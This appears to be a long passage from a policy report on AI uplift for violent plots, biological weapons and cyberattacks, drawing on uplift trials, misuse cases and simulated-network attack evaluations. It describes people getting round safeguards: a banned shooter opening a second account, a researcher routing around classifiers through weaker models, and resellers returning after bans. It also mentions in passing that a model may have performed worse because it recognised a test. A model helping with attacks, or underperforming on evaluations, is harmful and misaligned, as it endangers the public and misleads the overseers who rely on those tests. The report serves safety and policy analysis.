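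A plotter can use a chatbot without gaining abilities they would otherwise lack. According to *Terrorism and the internet*, 32% of 227 terrorists in Britain between 1998 and 2013 had already used the internet to prepare an attack. Some of today's plotters are presumably typing into a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine.

The best-documented case is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Eight people died and 27 were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified the 18-year-old shooter's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided the activity fell short of its threshold, and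 banned the account. It contacted the RCMP only after the shooting. The shooter had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only when police released the shooter's name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

It is harder to establish which stage the conversations concerned. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by victims' families describes the flag as one for "gun violence activity and planning", which could mean any of the four stages. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a later media investigation, which alleges that some of the questions concerned acquisition and logistics and that the chatbot took part in violent fantasies during the months before the attack.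 These are allegations, and the families' account is one side of a court case.

Two American cases are unresolved. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In Massachusetts, prosecutors say a teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (Tsui and Riess, 2026). The Massachusetts case isn't terrorism, and a request for a story fits none of the four stages well. If the prosecutors are right, though, the case shows that a sign of intent can closely resemble a very common use of ChatGPT,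 asking for fiction.

None of these accounts shows that an attacker would have failed without the chatbot. They are better evidence of what a developer can notice than of how much the chatbot helped.

### Should a model refuse questions about targets, or watch for them?

Some people argue that refusing to help with target selection achieves little, because the information is public and ordinary people want it. They often also argue that questions about targets are a good place to notice intent.

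The first claim is fairly well supported. At least 38% of the lone attackers in Schuurman and colleagues' study went to look at a target in person, while the researchers could confirm online research on targets for only 11%. The 11% figure would surely be higher today, because the cases are old and the researchers had no information on online research for 44% of them. But anyone who can walk past a building doesn't need a model to describe it. Surveillance reports were also rare among the first clues in Strom's study, which suggests that looking at a target seems ordinary to bystanders, and a classifier probably wouldn't flag it either.

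Requests to compare targets are an exception. At least 60% of the lone attackers faced constraints when choosing a target, including how accessible and how well protected it was, and 36% considered more than one target. The plotters who rejected Dover Air Force Base because of its security made the same kind of comparison. A model that ranked several places by how easy they would be to attack would do part of the attacker's planning, even if every fact it used was public. Refusing such requests would inconvenience few people, unlike refusing all questions about public buildings.

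A study of male jihadist offenders in Europe gives some support to the claim about noticing intent. *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide* compared 21 offenders in homicide-related cases with other terrorist offenders, and found that 86% of the first group had identified a target, against 37% of the others. This finding is useful to an investigator who already has a terrorism suspect, but much less useful to a developer, because almost all of a developer's users are harmless and the developer doesn't know whether a user asking about a place has chosen it as a target.

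Even open threats are fairly common. In *The Base Rate Study*, 7.8% of 2,108 people from the general population had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. Schuurman and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by looking for intent and capability together, since many people make threats but few take steps to carry them out. A developer can therefore infer little from a question about a school unless the same account has also expressed a wish to hurt people there and asked about weapons. Target selection is a good stage for detecting intent only if the safeguard has access to those other messages.

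### When should a developer alert the police?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's detection worked, at least on the attacker's first account. The dispute is about what the company did next. Its rule at the time was to contact the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI defended this caution partly by arguing that an unnecessary police visit can be distressing.

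By late February, OpenAI was saying that its revised rules would have sent the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the broadcaster DW reported.

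British Columbia then sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). The province has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. It is uncertain whether existing law makes OpenAI liable. A lawyer's commentary on the province's plans calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real (Lee, 2026, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*).

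The studies of plots give good reason to doubt that developers should wait until violence is imminent before reporting a user. Planning often starts two or three months before an attack, and leakage can start years before. A developer that waits for imminence misses most of the period in which other people have stopped plots. Banning the user without a report may make matters worse, because the developer loses track of someone it has just judged dangerous, and the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

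One call may not have been enough. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in seven of the 18 plots that attackers carried out. In four, the authorities failed to follow up the clue properly, and in the other three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Before the 1999 Columbine school shooting, police had a complaint that one of the attackers was boasting online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search they had planned. Of the lone attackers Schuurman studied, 27% were suspected of terrorism while they were preparing.

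More reports could make such failures more common. Strom and colleagues interviewed 20 police and intelligence staff and heard that local agencies tend to pass on anything with the slightest possible link to terrorism, which may fill federal databases with reports of little value. A legal duty to report every violent message would give AI companies the same incentive to over-report, on a far larger scale. It would also expose many people to police attention for fiction, anger or a bad joke, and some people who want help with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them.

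A test of how specific and credible the threat is seems better than either extreme. To help police rank incoming tips, Strom and colleagues propose asking whether the behaviour is threatening, atypical, significant, credible and specific, but not whether an attack is imminent. Under such a test, a user who named a school and had begun looking for weapons would warrant a report even with no date in mind, while a user who wrote a violent story would not. The developer will have trouble deciding where to set its threshold unless police tell it which of its reports mattered. Local agencies complained to Strom and colleagues that they rarely got such feedback on the information they passed on.

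## At which stages does AI help with biological weapons?

Too few people have attempted biological attacks for anyone to study their failures the way Strom and colleagues studied bomb plots. Researchers rely instead on the history of a few weapons programmes, and on experiments in which volunteers attempt written or harmless versions of the work. The history suggests that people usually get stuck on the hands-on stages. In most experiments so far, AI has helped volunteers much less with hands-on work than with answering research questions.

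### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an online essay on AI and biological risk, the cult had about $1 billion and specialists including doctors and engineers, but the essay attributes its failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions convey poorly. Each step of laboratory work requires dozens of small judgements, and someone in an improvised laboratory may need weeks to learn why one failed, if they ever do.

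Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has argued for this view at length. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found that intangible obstacles held back small programmes, including Aum's and South Africa's, just as they did large ones. Secrecy made the obstacles worse, because people in a covert programme can share less of what they know.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a weapon designed at one institute and produced at a separate plant. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions but still took five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took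 three more years of experiments. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the Hear This Idea podcast, she recalls asking a former weapons scientist she interviewed whether a terrorist group could do the work. He first said it would be easy, but after she had him go through the process stage by stage, he decided that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way, which suggests that experts asked about a whole attack may give a higher probability than experts asked about each stage.

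Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. A user without the right background can't tell whether a model's instructions are correct, and even perfect instructions need adapting to the user's laboratory. She also thinks a single person can never hold all the necessary tacit knowledge. People hold some of it without realising, and some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up.

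This history is a weaker guide to small attacks than to large ones. State programmes wanted large numbers of reliable weapons, and a group willing to settle for something crude might need less skill. Aum may also have failed partly because it was trying to avoid discovery. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself counts the cult among the programmes that interrupted their work or moved equipment because they feared being found. None of these programmes had an AI assistant that could answer follow-up questions at any hour.

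Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a requirement. They think successful technical projects share certain elements that a language model can describe for a motivated user to follow. They questioned three models released in 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on work relevant to dangerous pathogens. They also argue that the usual benchmarks overlook how AI could help people who already have some skill. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects language models to replace some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

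The two sides disagree partly about what tacit knowledge is. If it consists of laboratory tips that experts could write down but usually don't, a model that has absorbed enough tips can pass them on. If it includes movements and judgements that experts make without noticing, no text contains them. Even then, a novice may not need to copy an expert exactly, because a model could help diagnose each failure until something worked. Brent and McKelvey's test can't settle this, because they assessed what the models wrote and no novice tried to carry it out. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about the recent evidence in general. They say it shows that models have certain abilities and that machines can automate some tasks, but not that anyone could complete a weapon with them.

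### The first experiments tested planning

In OpenAI's five-stage experiment from early 2024, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students' answers by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both. If the difference between the groups was real, GPT-4 helped the biologists more than the students.

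The American research organisation RAND (2024) published the results of an exercise in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the groups. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning, but wanted to repeat the exercise with more models and researchers to make it more sensitive. Because the experts rated each plan as a whole, the result doesn't show whether a model helped at one stage and misled the team at another.

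These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They tested models several generations old, and neither involved any laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, in addition to the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

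The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The people with AI did better on some measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

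The main result is only weak evidence that AI has no effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. A perfect safeguard might therefore cut the risk by as much as 62%, or not reduce it at all.

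Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. Its best estimate of the uplift factor on a typical task was 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems most likely, and a very large one seems unlikely for these users and models.

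The trial also provides some evidence for each side of the tacit-knowledge debate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people learn practical skills by watching others. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill, and more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. AI also helped most clearly on that task.

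### Computer tasks and written plans

The gains were much larger when novices worked on tasks at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with only the internet and sometimes with several AI models as well. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, each using only one of these two setups.

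Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with novices, so the novices were not getting the best answers out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

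The figure of 4.16 compares the accuracy of answers to hard questions, so it isn't an uplift factor for a stage of an attack. An attacker could answer four times as many questions correctly without becoming four times as likely to finish that stage. Only ten people supplied the results on the written questions, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Some answers were available online, although the researchers cut one problem set short for that reason. Still, the effect is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

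Anthropic has run its own trials before releasing models. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anterola and colleagues compiled scores from a different series of trials, in which people wrote laboratory protocols. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. In a trial of Mythos Preview in April 2026, no plan was both much better because of the model and likely to succeed.

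These trials come closer to covering a whole attack than any benchmark does, but they are small, outsiders can't repeat them, and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for the scores. The apparent dip with Opus 4.6 may be noise, or the model may have recognised the test and performed worse because of it.

A more recent planning trial, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), had a very different result from Zhang's. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Half used Beam, Reflection's new model, and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points.

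Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet, but it does show that most complete beginners couldn't turn a strong model's knowledge into a workable plan in an afternoon. The one high score matters more than the averages suggest, because a developer worried about a catastrophe cares about the most successful user at least as much as the typical one.

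### Why the gains differ by stage

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and identify the main kind of barrier at each. The stages include enhancement (making an agent more dangerous) but not magnification. The table lists these barriers alongside the results of AI tests, including Reflection AI's comparison of 13 open-weight models.

| Stage | Main barrier | What tests of AI show |
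|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | Models score near the maximum on a standard set of written questions |
| Acquisition | Physical access and screening | Eleven of 13 models solved every problem in a small computer design test at least once in three tries |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | Models beat experts on written laboratory questions but are well short of full marks |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | No agreed test |
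| Delivery | Physical and operational | No agreed test |
| Evasion | Institutions that watch for attacks | The best model averaged 46% on a small computer test about screening |

The tests of ideation are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. Models outscored experts on the tests of enhancement some time ago, but those tests are not saturated. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, above the expert reference score of 31%. Experts averaged 21% on a set of practical virology questions, and the best model scored 56%.

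A language model produces text, so it helps most at stages that require only text. A written answer can be correct the first time, but in a laboratory the user has to recognise which part of the answer is wrong, carry out the rest by hand and wait, sometimes for days, to see whether it worked. A single mistake can ruin all the earlier work. This would explain why novices using models could outperform experts on written questions, while 94% of the people in the laboratory trial of the same generation of models, counting both groups, could not finish the core tasks.

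But a simple division between information and handiwork doesn't fit all the evidence. In the laboratory trial, AI helped most clearly with growing cells, a manual skill. The models did worse at the DNA task, which required them to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and the models frequently got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the requests were no more likely to be correct. Most participants in the Reflection trial scored zero, even though it was entirely written. Novices seem to benefit when a model can answer a narrow question or give reliable step-by-step instructions, but much less when they have to combine many answers and can't spot the bad ones.

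If that is right, people with some training should gain more than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that they would, because users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but all their participants were novices, so the trial could hardly have detected the difference.

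The measured uplift gives developers a reason to apply safeguards to AI help with research and planning. How much harm this prevents depends on who would receive the help, because a beginner with an excellent plan will probably still fail in the laboratory, while a plan may be what someone with laboratory skills lacks.

### What newer models and automation change

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and later models are much more capable. As a result, developers have become less sure of their own tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's evaluations clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions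 on the most capable ones.

Some of the weaknesses that held participants back in 2025 may already be gone. The models' errors in the DNA task were in computer analysis, and recent scores on computer design tasks suggest that current models would make fewer of them. Users are also getting more practice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although a model has a better chance of explaining a failed experiment when it is given one. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

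Automating laboratory work could matter more than improving models' answers. Anterola and colleagues point to systems that connect AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) to robots or to smart glasses that guide a person through laboratory work. When a machine does the handling, the skill barrier becomes partly an information barrier, the kind that models lower most easily. Anterola and colleagues think the physical and hands-on bottlenecks still hold but are weakening, and that nobody should assume they will last.

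AI agents may also make specialised software easier to use. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), they may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted biological design tools from public papers and open-source programs. This would mainly help with designing a biological agent, which would still have to be produced and tested.

Automation seems likely to help skilled people first. So far, trained researchers have produced the most impressive results with these systems, and automation doesn't supply a laboratory to someone who has none. Regulators may find out late if that changes. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that testing lags behind the models, and that tacit knowledge and the variability of biological data make the gap especially hard to close.

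### Who has asked for help

Until 2026, the public evidence on AI and biological weapons came almost entirely from tests. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases from its own platform in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support weapons development. It banned the accounts but withheld the names and institutions, and it does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm.

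In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and resist immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the reseller, but it returned within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same line of research.

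In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the whole exchange took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Claude helped to plan the study, analyse data and edit the write-up. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical.

In the third case, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifiers allowed the application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus. The last two cases involved computer-aided design of toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The classifiers allowed most of that work too, because Anthropic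 had built them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these users were experts designing new compounds.

All five were working scientists, several with links to state programmes, unlike the beginners whom most uplift trials recruit. They wanted help with ideas, study design, data analysis and writing, which belong to the ideation and enhancement stages. Nobody in the published accounts asked about formulation or delivery. They also didn't need Claude to teach them basic laboratory skills, and in at least two cases the researchers seem to have had access to suitable laboratories.

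Uplift probably differs between trained scientists and novices. A trained virologist could have written the grant application without Claude, so the model may have saved weeks of work without making success much more likely. The time saved could still matter, because a research group that plans faster can attempt more.

Five cases can't show who usually seeks this kind of help, especially since Anthropic chose them because they were notable and can see only its own platform. Anthropic would have little to investigate if a classifier stopped a novice at the first question, and nothing if the novice used a downloaded model. The cases are also ambiguous. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).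 When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer intent in such technical work, and that developers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access. The evidence supports the first conclusion well. In the third case, nothing in the request distinguished a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher, so any useful warning had to come from information about the account and the institution behind it.

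### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in the evidence is at the final stages, since none of these trials tested practical work on formulation or release. The view that AI can't help much there rests on the history of state programmes and on expert judgement.

No trial has tested whether people can join the stages together. Hong and colleagues split their workflow into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and never required participants to carry one product through from beginning to end. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers joining the stages one of the main obstacles to making a weapon. Biological agents are sensitive to handling, and each new stage exposes them to contamination and changed conditions. Both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. A model that improves performance on every separate task might therefore help less with the whole project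 than those gains suggest, or more if it can keep track of a long project better than a disorganised group can.

The laboratory trial also left out acquisition. Participants worked in a finished laboratory already stocked with supplies, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing. A real attacker would have to build or borrow a laboratory and avoid attention throughout. No experiment shows whether AI helps much with these tasks, or how many of the nine people who succeeded would have done so if they had to work in secret.

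The gap in evidence about trained users may be the easiest to fill. Anterola and colleagues point out that many evaluations focus on novices, which makes it hard to judge the danger from experts with AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes observing scientists who use AI in their ordinary experiments to see what they can do with it, where they run into trouble and how they solve it. The US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health could help organise the work, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests. Researchers could measure uplift at several laboratory stages this way without asking anyone to work on a weapon.

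## At which stages does AI help with cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks because researchers can let a model break into a simulated network without endangering anyone. Criminals and state hackers have also used AI often enough to leave a record. But the evidence goes out of date quickly. In early 2025, models mostly saved attackers time on separate tasks. By the summer of 2026, several could take over a small, undefended test network without human help.

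### Which stages cost attackers the most

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked at which of the seven stages of the cyber kill chain AI could make an attack much cheaper. They work at Google DeepMind and had access to Google's threat intelligence. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with reports on real break-ins, and chose seven typical attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages), malicious software, and attacks that use "zero-days", flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

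Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the bottlenecks in these attacks. They drew a list of candidates from incident reports and checked it by surveying ten of Google's experts in offensive security. The experts considered 13 famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they estimated the days of work and the direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

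| Kill chain stage | Broad stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Examples of recorded AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Target selection | 7 | 19% | Researching organisations, their staff and known software flaws |
| Weaponization | Acquisition | 9 | 36% | Help with malicious code; fake company profiles |
| Delivery | Acquisition | 4 | 8% | More persuasive fraudulent messages |
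| Exploitation | Acquisition | 4 | 10% | Researching weaknesses in particular systems |
| Installation | Logistics | 2 | 3% | Help with installing software on a victim's system |
| Command and control | Logistics | 3 | 6% | Help with managing machines remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Logistics | 5 | 18% | Finding sensitive documents; automating theft |

Acquisition accounts for more than half of the cost, mostly because weaponization is expensive. Without SolarWinds, the figure for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%. The survey is small, and its cases are among the most damaging attacks in history. An ordinary fraudster who buys ready-made tools may spend very little on weaponization.

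This method can rank stages differently from the product formula because costs add up across stages, whereas probabilities multiply. In the product formula, the same proportional cut has the same effect at every stage. But halving the cost of weaponization would make the average attack 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. A developer has reason to care about both costs and probabilities, since cheaper attacks probably mean more attempts.

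### Cheaper attacks or new abilities?

For the last part of the framework, Rodriguez and colleagues tested a model on skills related to the bottlenecks. The security company Pattern Labs supplied 50 unpublished challenges, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text using no more than 30 commands.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (mostly avoiding detection), 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation. The model often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of a generic plan. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at avoiding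 detection because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They mainly argue that AI can be dangerous without giving anyone a new ability. For example, finding a zero-day can take experts months, so only well-funded groups have been able to carry out some complex attacks. If AI makes the expensive stages cheap, many more people can afford to attack. They therefore propose tracking the cost of a fixed set of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods.

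The scores are now out of date, but the argument has held up fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with experts supervising but giving no hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Whether AI reduces the work of an attack or adds a new ability depends partly on who is using it. An intelligence agency that already employs people to do this would save a lot of work, while a small criminal gang with no such experts would gain a new ability.

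### Whole attacks on a simulated network

Separate challenges don't test whether a model can link the stages of an attack, so the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

No model finished the attack before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

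| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in OpenAI's report; 3 of 10 in AISI's | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | Not given |

The Opus 5 result comes from its July 2026 system card, which the blog post *It was in the system card* quotes. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published for both models.

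Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. But the change from no successes to eight is much harder to attribute to luck.

Small improvements at each step of a long attack can greatly increase how often a model completes the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that passed each step 96.3% of the time would finish three attacks in ten, and one that passed each step 98.4% of the time would finish six in ten. A test of single steps might barely show this improvement.

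The range also gives a rough idea of how far costs have fallen. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the salary used in the DeepMind survey, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost around $5,000. Neither model finished the attack, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But even if a more capable model cost ten times as much and succeeded six times in ten, each completed attack would cost about $1,400 on average.

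Real networks are harder to attack than the test network, which had no active defenders or defensive software. Mythos Preview also started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing agents against active defenders, because models may soon do too well on networks without them for the tests to be informative.

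Newer results suggest that the agents may now be weakest at avoiding detection. The security company Irregular tested Astra on a set of shorter challenges, and its average success rate was 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had done best at avoiding detection and worst at exploitation. The two sets of challenges differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the ranking of the skills has changed.

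This weakens the argument in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) that evaluations tended to overlook evasion and keeping long-term access, and that AI could be particularly effective in these areas. Evaluators still have good reason to test evasion, but part of the reason now is that poor evasion may limit an otherwise capable agent. Irregular also gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

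### Why experts and range tests find different bottlenecks

Researchers disagree about which stages matter most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI helps attackers most at initial access (getting into the network), execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (damaging or disrupting the victim's systems). Anterola and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study of AISI's cyber range by Folkerts and colleagues, which found bottlenecks at lateral movement (getting from one computer to others on the network) and exfiltration (copying data out).

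Part of the disagreement arises because Barrett and colleagues estimated how much AI helps an attacker, while Folkerts and colleagues observed where an AI agent gets stuck. Both groups could be right, since an agent that gets stuck at a stage probably doesn't help much there. If so, a developer would put safeguards at the stages Barrett and colleagues identified and keep testing new models at the stages where agents get stuck.

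The range couldn't have shown that initial access was the bottleneck, because AISI gives the agent a fixed way in. The attacks also differ in their goals, since Barrett's human experts considered criminals who hold a small or medium-sized company's data to ransom, whereas the agent on the range tries to take over the whole network. Anterola and colleagues borrowed Barrett's estimates for their own model of a takeover and admit that the two don't match well. When they varied the chances of success at lateral movement and exfiltration within plausible limits, the overall chance of success moved between about 5% and 12%. The uncertainty about these two stages is large, but it isn't enough to explain why their other estimate, based on the range, was 60%.

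Expert estimates also have weaknesses. For eight of Barrett's nine scenarios, the only estimates of uplift came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five different imaginary experts. On the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes predicted that AI would reduce an attacker's chances, partly because its ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI. Both the human and simulated experts had to infer real-world effects from a model's scores on two sets of security problems, neither of which tested skill at deceiving people.

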